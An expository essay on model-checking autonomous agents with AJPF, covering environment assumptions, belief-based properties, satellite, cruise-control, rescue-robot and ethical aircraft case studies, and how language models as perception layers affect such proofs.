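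The unstructured environment is meant to be an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If the agent never does something in such a model, it never does it in the real system. However, AJPF may report a counterexample that could never happen in the real system, and an engineer has to work out whether it is a false alarm.

With a structured environment, there are fewer false alarms and the search is smaller, but the proof only applies while the assumptions are true.

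Ferrando and colleagues measured the reduction in checking for an adaptive cruise control with four predicates: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_brakes` and `driver_accelerates`. They checked that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe that it is safe or that it is braking. The unstructured check took 7,378 states and 12 minutes 7 seconds. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated at some point. These assumptions reduced the check to 2,947 states and 4 minutes 33 seconds.

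The assumption about the speed limit is odd for a cruise control, whose main task is to reach the limit by itself. If the driver has not touched the accelerator since the agent started, the proof does not cover the moment when the agent reaches the limit.

The assumption about safe acceleration can hide a danger. The original agent would not accelerate in unsafe conditions, even if the driver pressed the pedal. The researchers removed this restriction so the driver could override the agent. The property then failed in the unstructured environment because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking, but it still held in the structured environment. In a motorway simulation, a driver could crash the car this way. The proof does not apply to such a driver, although software can check for broken assumptions while the system runs.

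Sometimes only the structured check finishes. Ferrando and colleagues also programmed an agent for a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. The agent's environment has eight predicates, which record whether the wheels, mast and arm are ready, whether a movement is complete, and whether the mast and arm are open or closed. AJPF ran out of memory on the unstructured version. With nine constraints, it checked the property in 51 seconds, using 10,438 states.

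Two of these constraints rule out the mast being both open and closed, and likewise the arm, which reduces the 256 subsets to 144. Three require all the parts to be ready before any movement can be complete. Under the other four, commands to open or close the mast or arm always work, so the proof doesn't cover a jammed mast.

An engineer can go much further and build one particular world. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) does this for a Gwendolen agent that drives a taxi around a grid. If a collision is unavoidable, the agent should choose the obstacle that would do the least damage. AJPF checked this with the taxi starting in square (2,1), one passenger to collect, and obstacles in (1,1), (2,2) and (2,0). The check could vary how much damage each obstacle would do, but not where the obstacles were. Even with the obstacles fixed,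 it covered 25,465 states, more than any of the satellite checks described below, so a large number of states does not show that a proof covers a wide range of situations.

### When the inputs can change

Dennis and colleagues also limited the search by treating reasoning as instantaneous and assuming that only actions take time. The environment therefore picks new predicates only when the agent acts. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of the software in which the environment also picks new predicates when the agent sleeps.

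This still allows for actions that fail. After the agent asks for a different fuel line, `broken(x)` disappears in some branches and remains in others.

But when the agent runs on a real system, the Gwendolen interpreter collects new percepts after every reasoning step. A thruster could break between two actions of a plan, and AJPF would not examine that run. So even an unstructured environment leaves out some behaviour of the real system. It is an over-approximation only if nothing relevant changes while the agent is reasoning. This assumption is probably reasonable for a slowly drifting satellite, but less so for a car in heavy traffic.

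### A satellite in low Earth orbit

A satellite in low Earth orbit, about 250 to 2,000 kilometres up, circles the Earth in roughly 90 minutes. It is in contact with any one ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it helps if the satellite can handle problems by itself. In the study by Dennis and colleagues, several satellites had to move into formation, and each had to cope with a broken fuel line.

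The team had not written the code with verification in mind. They first tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent caused hardware failures at chosen moments, and then in a laboratory on physical models of the satellites, which they could push off course by hand. They model-checked the reasoning engine only after the system worked.

They wanted to show that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position, which was the middle of a line. In a random environment, this is false. There is always a run in which the agent asks for a plan and never receives one, or in which it follows the plan and never arrives. The verifiers therefore stated what they needed to assume:

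| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Planning succeeds | If the agent asks for a plan to reach a position, it eventually believes it has one |
| Plan execution succeeds | If the agent executes a plan, it eventually believes it is in position |
| Changing the line succeeds | If the agent changes a thruster's fuel line, it eventually stops believing that the thruster is broken |
| No irreparable breaks | If the agent believes a thruster is broken, it never afterwards believes it has aborted because of thruster failure |

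In AJPF's property language, the assumption about planning is

□( A(ag1, query(get_close_to(middle, P))) → ◇B(ag1, have_plan(middle, plan)) )

where `ag1` is the satellite's agent. The property to check then has the form "if planning succeeds and plan execution succeeds, then eventually the agent believes it is maintaining the middle position". Runs in which an assumption fails can't violate this property.

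The assumption about irreparable breaks differs from the other three because the agent itself adds the belief "aborted" when it gives up. The assumption therefore excludes runs because of what the agent decides as well as what the hardware does.

These results are for a single satellite and were obtained on a MacBook with 8 GB of memory. The numbers of subsets are calculated from the inputs the researchers list, assuming each input can be present or absent independently.

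| Property | Possible faults | Subsets | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and plan execution succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| If plan execution succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is in position, or it never believes it has a plan | None | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken | x, y and z | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
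| Under all four assumptions, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | x only | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

All four properties held. In the longest check, AJPF processed only about three and a half states per second, and Dennis and colleagues call the technology's slowness their most urgent problem. Checking time did not rise in proportion to the number of states, because some states required the agent to do a lot of logical inference.

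The property with three possible faults is fairly weak, because an agent that believed a thruster was broken and did nothing would satisfy it. The property in the last row is more useful because it requires the agent to recover and get into position, but it covers faults in only one thruster.

### What the checks left out

The satellite's full vocabulary has more than 33 million subsets, and the largest of these checks used 256. The verifiers got there by leaving inputs out:

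- All the checks on a single satellite used only the middle position, so the agent never received `close_to(left)` or a plan for going there.
- The two checks without faults never supplied `broken` or any information about fuel lines.
- The check that required recovery never supplied `broken(y)` or `broken(z)`. Adding the corresponding assumptions for those thrusters would have made the search too large to finish in a reasonable time.
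- No check supplied a belief that a thruster was using line 2. This probably matters little, because the agent decides whether it can repair a thruster by asking only whether the thruster is on line 1.

These omissions make the environment structured, though it still chooses randomly among the remaining inputs. The published results list the inputs for each check, so a reader can find out what the proof covers without studying the code of a complicated simulation. Dennis and colleagues see this as an important advantage of their method.

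An assumption about the environment can thus be stated in the property or built into the environment. Anyone who reads the property can see an assumption stated there, such as "planning succeeds", but the model checker has to track it, which makes the search larger. Building the assumption into the environment, as with the absence of `broken(y)`, makes the search smaller, but the assumption then doesn't appear in the property. Someone who read only the property in the last row of the results table would not know that the y and z thrusters are assumed never to break.

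### The leader of the formation

A separate agent tells the satellites which positions to take. It controls no hardware and has no abstraction engine, so all its inputs are messages from the other agents. The verifiers identified these in much the same way, by searching the satellites' code for every message a satellite might send. They found two, one reporting that a satellite is maintaining its position and the other that it has aborted because of thruster failure.

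For a team of four satellites, the verification assumed that each satellite eventually reports that it is in position once the leader has given it instructions. Under this assumption, AJPF proved that the leader eventually believes the team has formed a line, exploring 1,381 states in 18 minutes 6 seconds. It also proved that the leader never believes it has given two satellites the same position. When the team had to form a square and then change to a line, the check explored 3,333 states and took over an hour.

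The verifiers left out the message about thruster failure to save time. Their method also can't account for messages that don't appear in anyone's code, such as a corrupted message or one from an unknown agent. They say they did not consider malicious agents.

They also checked that a satellite tells the leader it is maintaining its position only if it believes this is true. The check involved 472 states and took a little over three minutes.

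### The missing plans

The checks exposed errors that simulation and physical testing had missed. The agent had no suitable plan for some cases in which information changed very quickly. For example, it might have already aborted its manoeuvre when it received a report that another thruster had broken, or it might have fixed a thruster and then received a report that the same one was broken again.

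The team added plans for these cases. In the published code, if a thruster breaks after the agent has aborted, the agent just deletes any record that this thruster was fixed. For a thruster that breaks again after a repair, the code has this plan:

`+broken(X) : {B repairable(X, Y), B fixed(X), ~B aborted(thruster_failure)} ← -fixed(X), +!abort(thruster_failure) [perform];`

If a thruster that the agent has already fixed breaks again but still looks repairable, the agent deletes the record of the repair and aborts, unless it has already aborted. The ordinary repair plan applies only to thrusters that have not already been fixed, and another plan deals with thrusters that can't be repaired. A thruster that looks repairable but has already been fixed would match neither plan.

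Testing missed this because the gremlin caused failures at chosen moments, so a tester would have had to think of breaking the same thruster again right after its repair. The random environment can supply `broken(x)`, withdraw it and supply it again on three successive choices, so AJPF checks this sequence along with all the others.

Dennis and colleagues don't report the number or severity of the errors they found. But the example shows that an environment with only a few inputs can expose mistakes in code that has already passed its tests.

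### Are contradictory inputs unrealistic?

An unstructured environment also supplies combinations of predicates that seem impossible. When Dennis and colleagues checked their cruise control, the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time in some branches. One might object that checking such cases with AJPF wastes time, and that an engineer may change a good program to handle something that never happens.

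Dennis and colleagues reply that it is debatable whether such inputs are an over-approximation, since a malfunctioning sensor could send contradictory information. In this case, such inputs can occur without a sensor failure. The abstraction engine derives `driver_brakes` from one pedal and `driver_accelerates` from the other, and nothing in its code prevents both beliefs from being present, so a driver with a foot on each pedal would produce both. Ferrando and colleagues warned in 2018 that if a cruise control crashes when it receives both beliefs, a structured check that never combines them will still succeed.

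The verification could include the combination here because the published agent responds to the accelerator only if the driver is not braking, so it behaves sensibly when it receives both beliefs. With the contradictory cases included, AJPF proved that the car accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front.

Whether a combination of predicates can occur depends on how the abstraction engine produces them. If one piece of code always withdraws "in position" before it adds "out of position", an engineer can rule out having both at once by inspecting that code, although the proof then relies on the code as well as the list of predicates. If the two beliefs come from separate sensors, the engineer can't rule out the combination from their meanings alone. For example, one faulty switch could make a rover believe that its mast is both open and closed, even though this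 is physically impossible.

An engineer can also avoid some contradictions by choosing different predicates. If the rover had a single predicate, `mast_open`, it could never believe that the mast was both open and closed, and there would be two cases to check instead of four. But the agent couldn't distinguish a mast jammed halfway from a closed one.

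## What a proof about beliefs says about the world

AJPF proved that, under certain assumptions, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position. Its operators presumably care more about whether it actually is. Dennis and colleagues deliberately prove statements about beliefs, and they need further assumptions, especially about the sensors, to draw any conclusion about the world.

### Beliefs in place of facts

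Engineers who verify a safety-critical system usually want to prove something like

□¬bad

which means "nothing bad ever happens". Here `bad` might stand for a collision. Dennis and colleagues replace this with a statement about the agent:

□B(agent, ¬bad)

They put this into words as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but strictly that is a different formula, □¬B(agent, bad). The two formulas differ when the agent has no opinion. A car with no information about collisions believes neither that one is happening nor that none is, so it satisfies □¬B(agent, bad) but fails the formula they wrote.

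AJPF can check only the literal version, because its property language does not allow "not" inside the belief operator B. To check the stronger version, an engineer has to give the agent a positive predicate, such as `safe`, and require the agent to believe it.

Statements about good outcomes change in the same way. "Something good eventually happens", or ◇good, becomes ◇B(agent, good).

A statement about the world and the matching statement about an agent's beliefs don't imply each other. A car with a dead distance sensor can crash without its agent believing that it has, and an oversensitive sensor can lead the agent to believe the car is crashing when the road is empty.

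Sometimes a belief also takes the place of an action. Under British air rules, two aircraft that approach each other head-on must both turn right. Michael Fisher, Dennis and Matt Webster translated this for an unmanned aircraft into the requirement that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes its direction is to the right. An aircraft with a jammed rudder could satisfy this requirement while flying straight ahead, as long as its agent believed its direction was to the right.

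### The argument for checking beliefs

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue for this approach in a 2013 review article, starting from the fact that nobody has a perfect model of the real world. An engineer can keep making the model more precise, but can never be certain what an action will lead to. A proof that nothing bad ever happens is therefore always a proof about some model.

A more detailed model can also make the proof harder to interpret. Dennis and colleagues point out that the code of such a model contains many assumptions about how the world behaves, which users and even the modellers may overlook. They prefer to state such assumptions in the theorem, as they did with "planning succeeds" for the satellite.

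Fisher, Dennis and Webster also compare the agent to a person. In their view, people behave safely if they consider all the information they have and competently make the safest decision they can. When regulators certify an aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, because they cannot examine the pilot's intentions in detail. An engineer can check whether an agent will try to keep the aircraft safe instead of assuming it.

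Finally, they argue that a robot that causes danger knowingly is worse than one that causes it by accident. An agent should never intend to do something it believes will end badly. They call this the most crucial thing to verify, though in the journal article by Dennis and colleagues it is only "one of the most crucial".

They conclude that engineers checking whether a system is correct should ask separately whether the agent makes the right choices given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. For instance, nobody can prove that a satellite will always stay on its path. But an engineer can show that the sensors will detect when the satellite leaves its path, and separately that an agent that believes the satellite has left its path will intend to return it. AJPF is used only to prove the claim about the agent's intention.

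One objection is that a proof about beliefs is worthless if the beliefs are false. A rescue robot with a dead camera would drive through the whole disaster area, conclude that it was empty and leave. It would still satisfy the property from the opening example, that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes it has found the person or believes the area is empty.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that this can happen. In their view, such a robot has made the best decision it could with the information it had, and the fault is in the information. The proof rules out a bad choice as a cause of disaster and leaves the accuracy of the beliefs as an explicit assumption that anyone can question.

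An agent can make bad choices even when its beliefs are true. When researchers tried to prove that a satellite would always reach its path, the proof failed and exposed several bugs. One bug, which better sensors would not have fixed, made the satellite try to go to two places at once if a request to move elsewhere arrived while it was recovering from a fault.

The comparison with people is less convincing, since we also blame drivers who crash because they didn't look. An agent only has information from its predicates, so the equivalent mistake would be a badly designed abstraction engine, which checking the agent's choices can't detect. If the agent has no predicate for some danger, it can never knowingly choose that danger, even if its actions often cause it.

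### A rescue robot on nine squares

Dennis and colleagues use the example of a robot searching a 3 × 3 grid for a buried person to show how to get from beliefs to facts. The robot can detect the person only from the same square. It drives to a square that it hasn't checked. If it doesn't come to believe that a person is there, it records the square as empty and moves on.

AJPF checked that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square:

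□¬B(s, human) → ( ◇B(s, at(0,0)) ∧ ◇B(s, at(0,1)) ∧ … ∧ ◇B(s, at(2,2)) )

Here `s` is the searching robot, ∧ means "and", and the right-hand side has nine parts, one for each square. During the check, the verification environment randomly supplied or withheld the predicate for seeing a person, but it contained no actual person.

The proof didn't need the robot's true position. In the published program, the movement plan adds the belief `at(X, Y)` before sending the command to drive there. A robot whose wheels jammed on the first square would therefore still believe that it had visited all nine.

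To conclude that the robot really finds the person, the researchers add three assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct sensors | The robot believes it sees a person if, and only if, it is in the same square as the person |
| Correct movement | The robot believes it is in a square if, and only if, it is in that square |
| Stationary person | There is one square where the person always is |

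The conclusion is that eventually the robot and the person are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the person. Suppose the person is in (2,1). The proof then goes like this:

1. Either the robot believes at some point that it sees a person, or it never does.
2. If it does, the sensors are correct, so the robot is in the person's square and has found them.
3. If it never does, the property that AJPF checked applies, so the robot eventually believes it is in (2,1).
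4. Movement is correct, so the robot really is in (2,1), and so is the person.
5. The sensors are correct, so the robot now believes it sees a person. This contradicts step 3, so the robot must find the person.

Only the fact used in step 3 comes from AJPF. The rest is ordinary logic, which the researchers also confirmed for the 3 × 3 grid using the Logics Workbench, an online theorem prover.

The proof uses the sensor assumption in two steps. Step 2 assumes that the sensors give no false alarms, and step 5 assumes that they never miss a person. A sensor that sometimes fails to detect people under thick rubble invalidates only step 5, but that is enough for the robot to leave someone behind.

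Taken literally, the movement assumption is false for the published program, because the robot starts to believe it is in the new square just before it drives there. The proof treats each move as instantaneous. This simplification is harmless as long as the robot waits until it has arrived before deciding that a square is empty.

### If the person moves

Suppose the person can crawl. The robot checks (0,0), finds nobody and moves on. The person then crawls from (2,1) to (0,0). The robot finds (2,1) empty, checks the remaining squares and believes that the whole area is empty. Its sensors and wheels worked perfectly, and each square was empty when the robot recorded it as empty. But the robot never finds the person, because step 4 fails when it reaches (2,1) and the person is no longer there.

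The formula for a stationary person is ∃square □at(human, square), where ∃ means "there is". Swapping ∃square and □ gives □∃square at(human, square), which means only that the person is always somewhere on the grid. That is also true of a person who crawls around, and it is not enough for the proof.

Dennis and colleagues emphasise that they had to state this assumption explicitly, which supports their claim that the method exposes assumptions. But a summary can still omit them. In the 2013 article, Fisher, Dennis and Webster summarise the same example and say that with accurate sensors and working motors, one can prove that either the robot will find the person or the area is actually empty. They don't mention that the person has to keep still.

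### The more careful robot is harder to verify

Dennis and colleagues then add a robot that lifts rubble. They check separately that the searcher sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that if the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes that person is free. If every message arrives, it follows that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free.

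The proof works for a lifter that concludes the person is free because it has moved some rubble. It fails for a more careful lifter that keeps lifting until its sensors report that the person is clear, because the sensors might never report that. For this lifter, the researchers could prove only that it eventually intends to free the person or believes the person is free. To recover the original result, they had to assume that whenever the lifter intends to free someone, it eventually believes the rubble is clear.

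So the stronger theorem is about the less careful robot. A programmer could make many such properties easier to prove by having the agent believe it has succeeded as soon as it has acted. To judge a theorem of the form "the agent eventually believes X", a reader has to find out what makes the agent adopt that belief.

### A cruise control with two proofs

For the adaptive cruise control, the researchers could rely on somebody else's proof about the physical world. In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved that cars that follow certain rules never collide. They proved the case of two cars in one lane with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, and extended the result to any number of cars and lanes.

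Under their rules, the car behind may always brake, and if it has stopped, it may stay where it is. It may choose any acceleration it is capable of only if the gap to the car in front is large enough:

gap > v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) − v_l²/(2B)

The following car's speed is v_f, and the leading car's is v_l. A is the greatest possible acceleration, and every car can brake with a deceleration of at least b and at most B. A car takes at most ε seconds to react. The formula covers the worst case, in which the leader brakes as hard as possible just as the follower, whose brakes are as weak as allowed, starts to accelerate.

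Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, and a reaction time of half a second:

| Part of the formula | What it represents | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_f²/(2b) | The follower's stopping distance with weak brakes | 90 m |
| (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) | The extra distance because it first accelerates for half a second | 21.35 m |
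| v_l²/(2B) | The leader's stopping distance with strong brakes | 56.25 m |

The gap has to be more than 90 + 21.35 − 56.25 = 55.1 metres.

Dennis and colleagues' agent receives the result of this calculation as the predicate `safe`. As described earlier, AJPF proved that the car accelerates only if it believes `safe`:

□( A(car, accelerate) → B(car, safe) )

According to Dennis and colleagues, this proof took 7,127 states and just under 7 minutes. They also proved that a version able to change lanes moves left or right only if it believes `safe_left` or `safe_right`. That proof took 8,366 states and over 23 minutes.

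To conclude that the car accelerates only when the gap really is large enough, we also need to know that the formula is true of the actual cars whenever the agent believes `safe`. Neither AJPF nor KeYmaera proves this. Dennis and colleagues assume that `safe` is calculated correctly, and say they aimed to show that the agent's other behaviour, such as trying to reach the speed limit, doesn't make it break the safety rule.

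### A missing term

Dennis and colleagues print the formula without the term εv_f in both the preprint and the journal article. This term is the distance the follower covers during the reaction time at its current speed, which is 15 metres in the example. Without it, the required gap shrinks from 55.1 to 34.1 metres.

With a gap of 40 metres, a program using the shorter formula would report `safe`. If the follower then accelerated for half a second while the leader braked as hard as it could, the follower would need 111.35 metres to stop but have only 96.25. It would hit the stationary leader at about 44 km/h.

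This may be a misprint, and the program the researchers tested may have used the full formula. AJPF's result would be the same either way, just as the satellite proofs don't depend on the pressure limit for a broken thruster.

### What the acceleration rule leaves out

The rules that Loos and colleagues proved safe also require a moving car to brake whenever the gap is too small. The property about acceleration doesn't require braking, so a car that did nothing when it lost the belief `safe` would satisfy it and could drive into the car in front at a constant speed.

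The published agent has a plan to brake when it loses the belief `safe`. If the agent starts up when the gap is already too small, it has no such belief to lose. It would wait until it could accelerate, and until then nothing in its program would make it brake.

The property that Ferrando and colleagues later checked on a similar agent does involve braking, but it requires only that the car brake "eventually", with no time limit. Loos and colleagues' proof requires the car to respond within ε seconds.

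### A distance sensor that reads high

Now suppose the program uses the full formula but the distance sensor reads 10 metres too high. The true gap is 50 metres, but the sensor reports 60, so the agent believes `safe`. It accelerates, and the leader brakes as hard as possible. The gap is about 5 metres too short for the follower to stop in time, and it hits the leader at about 26 km/h.

AJPF's theorem still holds, since the agent believed `safe` when it accelerated. KeYmaera's theorem also holds, but it doesn't apply to this car, which accelerated when the rules didn't allow it. Loos and colleagues assume that every car receives accurate updates within ε seconds, and they list sensor inaccuracy as future work.

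Errors in speed matter as well. If the follower overestimates the leader's speed by 2 metres per second, it also overestimates the leader's stopping distance and calculates a required gap that is almost 8 metres too small.

A sensor that reads low is much less dangerous. The agent fails to believe `safe` when it is true, so it may brake unnecessarily or never reach the speed limit, but it doesn't accelerate into too small a gap. Full sensor correctness means that the agent holds a belief exactly when it is true, but for the safety rule it is enough that `safe` is true whenever the agent believes it.

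An engineer can sometimes add a margin to ensure that `safe` is true whenever the agent believes it. If the sensor never reads more than 10 metres too high and the other inputs are accurate, the abstraction engine can do this by requiring a reading of more than 65.1 metres instead of 55.1. The engineer then assumes a limit on the sensor's error, which the manufacturer can test, instead of a perfect sensor.

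Many sensors are right only with some probability, and Dennis and colleagues want to prove theorems that take this into account. Their example is that if sensor data and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, then in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe that it is in a bad state. Such a theorem would still be about the agent's beliefs. A sensor that reports every half second produces 7,200 readings an hour, and at 98% reliability about 144 of them are wrong. Whether these cause an accident depends on which way they err and whether they come one at a time or all together.

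More recently, *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposed a systematic way to combine such results. An engineer writes a contract for each component, stating what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and uses logical rules to derive properties of the whole robot. Engineers can verify each contract by a different method. They might prove a planning component's contract mathematically, but the researchers expect them to verify machine-learning components mostly by testing. If a learned vision system measured the gap between the cars, the claim that `safe` is true when the agent believes it would rest on tests, even though the claims on either side of it had been proved. The researchers also use the contracts to generate software that checks whether they hold while the robot runs.

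### How much of the decision a predicate contains

A car's abstraction engine could supply a single predicate, `should_brake`, to an agent whose only plan is to brake when it believes it should. AJPF could prove almost instantly that the agent always follows this plan. The proof would be correct but nearly worthless, because the abstraction engine would have made the whole decision.

Real predicates also contain some judgement, but in very different amounts:

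| Predicate | What produces it | Judgement it contains | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| `broken(x)` | A comparison of fuel pressure with a limit | Such a low pressure means that the thruster is broken | Whether to change the fuel line, use a spare thruster or give up |
| `safe` | The distance formula | How hard cars can brake, how slowly they may react, and that the worst case is the right standard | Whether to accelerate, given the speed limit and what the driver is doing |
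| "This route may hit people" | A route planner | Who might be in the way, and how small a risk is worth mentioning | Which of the available routes is the least bad |

The agent does most of the difficult reasoning in the `broken(x)` example, which is why model checking found missing plans there. With `safe`, most of the safety reasoning is in the formula. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because the formula has its own proof, and AJPF can still catch a speed-limit plan that ignores it. The table's last predicate comes from research on ethical decisions, where nobody has a comparable proof for the part outside the agent.

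### An aircraft that ranks its options

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that has to choose between bad options and proved that it picks the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". The agent has a ranked list of ethical concerns and chooses the plan whose most serious violation is the least serious. If plans tie, it prefers the one that violates fewer concerns.

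An earlier version from 2013, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describe in detail, shows how this works. An unmanned aircraft is lining up on a runway when its brakes fail. Ahead of it, a manned aircraft is crossing. There are lights along both sides of the runway, and a member of staff has strayed onto the area to the right. The agent has no suitable plan, so it asks a planner for new routes. The planner labels each route with the concerns it may violate, and higher numbers are more serious:

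| Route | Concerns it may violate |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The most serious concern is 2 for turning left, 3 for turning right and 4 for going straight on, so the agent turns left.

The 2013 verification used a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft is still on a collision course. The planner then offers a left turn, an emergency landing and a return to base. AJPF explored what happens when each of these succeeds or fails. It checked that whenever the agent's chosen plan violates some concern, every other plan the agent hasn't yet tried violates one that is at least as serious. Checking each of the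 four properties took less than half a minute and 54 states.

Dennis, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a talk from 2023, lists three ways in which the 2016 study varied the agent's situation:

- The plans had no content, only labels, and AJPF tried every combination of violated concerns. The agent always chose the least unethical plan.
- The plans had fixed consequences, such as damage to infrastructure from landing on a road, and AJPF varied which plans were available. The agent landed on a road only if it had no field to land in.
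- The plans and their consequences were fixed, and AJPF varied whether each plan succeeded. Again the agent always chose the least unethical one.

The check on plans that contained only labels is the most general, because it shows that the agent applies its ranking correctly however the planner labels the routes. But it does not test whether the labels or the ranking are correct.

### What the study took as given

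The programmers supplied the ranking. The 2013 paper's code for the brake failure lists the four ranks in reverse, so that damaging the agent's own aircraft gets a 4 and hitting a manned aircraft gets a 1. This is presumably a slip, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. An agent that applied the paper's selection rule to these numbers would go straight on into the manned aircraft. One could still prove that this agent always picks the most ethical plan according to its ranking.

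Values that each look sensible can together produce a terrible decision. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a 2021 talk, Dennis gives the example of a smart home that refuses to evacuate people from a fire. The home assigns 10 points to their safety and −1 each to turning on the lights and making people leave. It also follows a traditional ethical principle that forbids intending any negative consequence, even for a good end. People can only become safe by leaving, which has a negative score, so the home may not intend it. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue more generally that asking the people affected for their values isn't enough to guarantee that such a system is correct.

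The labels matter at least as much as the ranking. The 2013 agent considers only whether a plan may violate a concern, not how likely or how severe the violation would be. Suppose one route carries a one-in-a-million risk of hitting somebody, and another will almost certainly lose the aircraft. If the planner labels both risks, the agent gives up the aircraft. If the planner omits the first risk because it is so small, the agent takes the first route. Choosing which risks the planner labels is therefore already an ethical decision.

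The 2013 prototype had no real planner. The programmers wrote the routes and labels by hand for each scenario. In *Towards verifiably ethical robot behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) describe a related robot whose "consequence engine" estimates the outcome of each action before a set of safety and ethical rules selects one. They verified the ethical decision-making, which depends on the engine's predictions much as the aircraft's choice depends on its labels.

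Another scenario in the 2013 paper shows what a wrong label could do. An aircraft is running out of fuel and can land in a field with power lines, in a field with people, or on an empty public road. The agent chooses the road, which is right if the road is really empty. But if the planner has missed a car there, the label doesn't mention people, and the agent lands on the car. It has still chosen the most ethical plan given its beliefs. In her 2021 and 2023 talks, Dennis lists how to get the information needed to start ethical reasoning as an open question.

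## What a language model in the layer does to the proof

The robot arm needed a separate vision system because no threshold on a single number can tell paper from brick. An engineer could now give this job to a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. The engineer would send it a picture of the tray and ask which predicates are true. A text-only language model could answer the same question from a written fault report.

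*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots, recommends roughly this role for such models. It proposes using them as "semantic extraction and abstraction engines", which supply an explicit description of the world but don't control the machine directly.

Much of what AJPF proved can still hold when a language model replaces the hand-written code, even though these models make mistakes and nobody can read their inner workings the way an engineer can read a threshold.

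### Why the proof can survive

Dennis and colleagues wrote their abstraction engines by hand and did not discuss language models. The following argument is an inference from their published method, and they don't make it themselves:

1. In an unstructured environment, AJPF checks the agent against every possible sequence of inputs, where each input is a set of predicates from the vocabulary.
2. If a model can affect the agent only by outputting predicates from that vocabulary, it gives the agent one of these sequences in every run.
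3. AJPF has therefore already checked every run that the agent could have with the model.
4. So any property that AJPF proved about the agent's beliefs and choices still holds, however often the model is wrong.

The argument doesn't depend on how likely each mistake is, since AJPF follows every branch, including those where a model makes the same mistake every time, makes it only at night, or always picks the worst possible predicates.

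*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same idea to proving that an AI agent's add-on skills stay within their permitted capabilities. It treats the language model as a "non-deterministic adversary". The proof allows for any output at any time, so it doesn't depend on how the model works inside.

Take the robot with the predicates `obstacle` and `path`, with its stop plan listed first. A box is lying on the path, and a vision-language model looks at the camera image. It has four possible outputs:

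| Model's output | What the robot does | Does it try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| `obstacle` and `path` | Tries to stop | Yes |
| `obstacle` | Tries to stop | Yes |
| Nothing | No plan applies | Yes |
| `path` | Follows the path and hits the box | Yes |

The property holds in every row, including the one with the collision. As with a faulty distance sensor, the agent chose correctly given its beliefs.

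Premise 2 contains several conditions, however, and a real system could fail any of them.

### Enforcing the vocabulary

An engineer can find every predicate in a hand-written abstraction engine by searching its code for `+Σ`. A language model has no such code, and it can output any text, including a predicate that nobody has thought of. Instructions in the prompt make this less likely but can't rule it out.

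An ordinary program therefore has to enforce the vocabulary. It can check each output against a list and discard anything that isn't on it, or it can restrict the model during generation so that the model can produce only permitted predicates.

An unlisted predicate can do harm even if no plan mentions it. Suppose the model outputs `broken(w)` for the satellite in low Earth orbit, which has only thrusters x, y and z. The agent's plans for broken thrusters use a variable for the thruster, so they also apply to w. The agent looks for a belief that w is on fuel line 1, finds none and concludes that it can't repair w. It then aborts its manoeuvre and asks for the thrusters to be switched off.

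The program also has to block predicates that the agent uses for its own records, such as `fixed(x)` and `aborted(thruster_failure)`. These look like any others, but in the verified system only the agent adds them.

In one respect, a filter is safer than taking the vocabulary from the code. Dennis and colleagues compiled their lists by hand and worried about overlooking an input. If an engineer generates both the filter and the verification environment from one list, the filter blocks any predicate missing from that list. The agent may miss something important, but it never receives an input that AJPF didn't test.

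A filter checks only the form of the output, so it accepts `broken(x)` whether or not thruster x is broken. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system that translates written requirements into temporal logic (formulas with symbols such as □ and ◇), has a similar limitation. A neural network writes the formula, and a conventional program checks that it can be satisfied and isn't trivially true, but the program can't check whether the formula means what the requirement meant.

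### The satellite's restricted inputs

The list must also match the arguments that AJPF actually checked. The satellite's full vocabulary has 25 predicates, but none of the checks on a single satellite used more than eight. To keep a model within one of these checks, a filter would have to be very strict:

| Check | What the model could output | Examples of what the filter would block |
|---|---|---|
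| The two checks without faults | `close_to(middle)` and `get_close_to(middle, plan)` | Every report of a broken thruster |
| Possible faults in x, y and z | The same two, `broken` for each thruster, and line 1 for each thruster | Any report that a thruster is on line 2 |
| Recovery from a fault in x | The same two, `broken(x)`, and line 1 for x | `broken(y)` and `broken(z)` |

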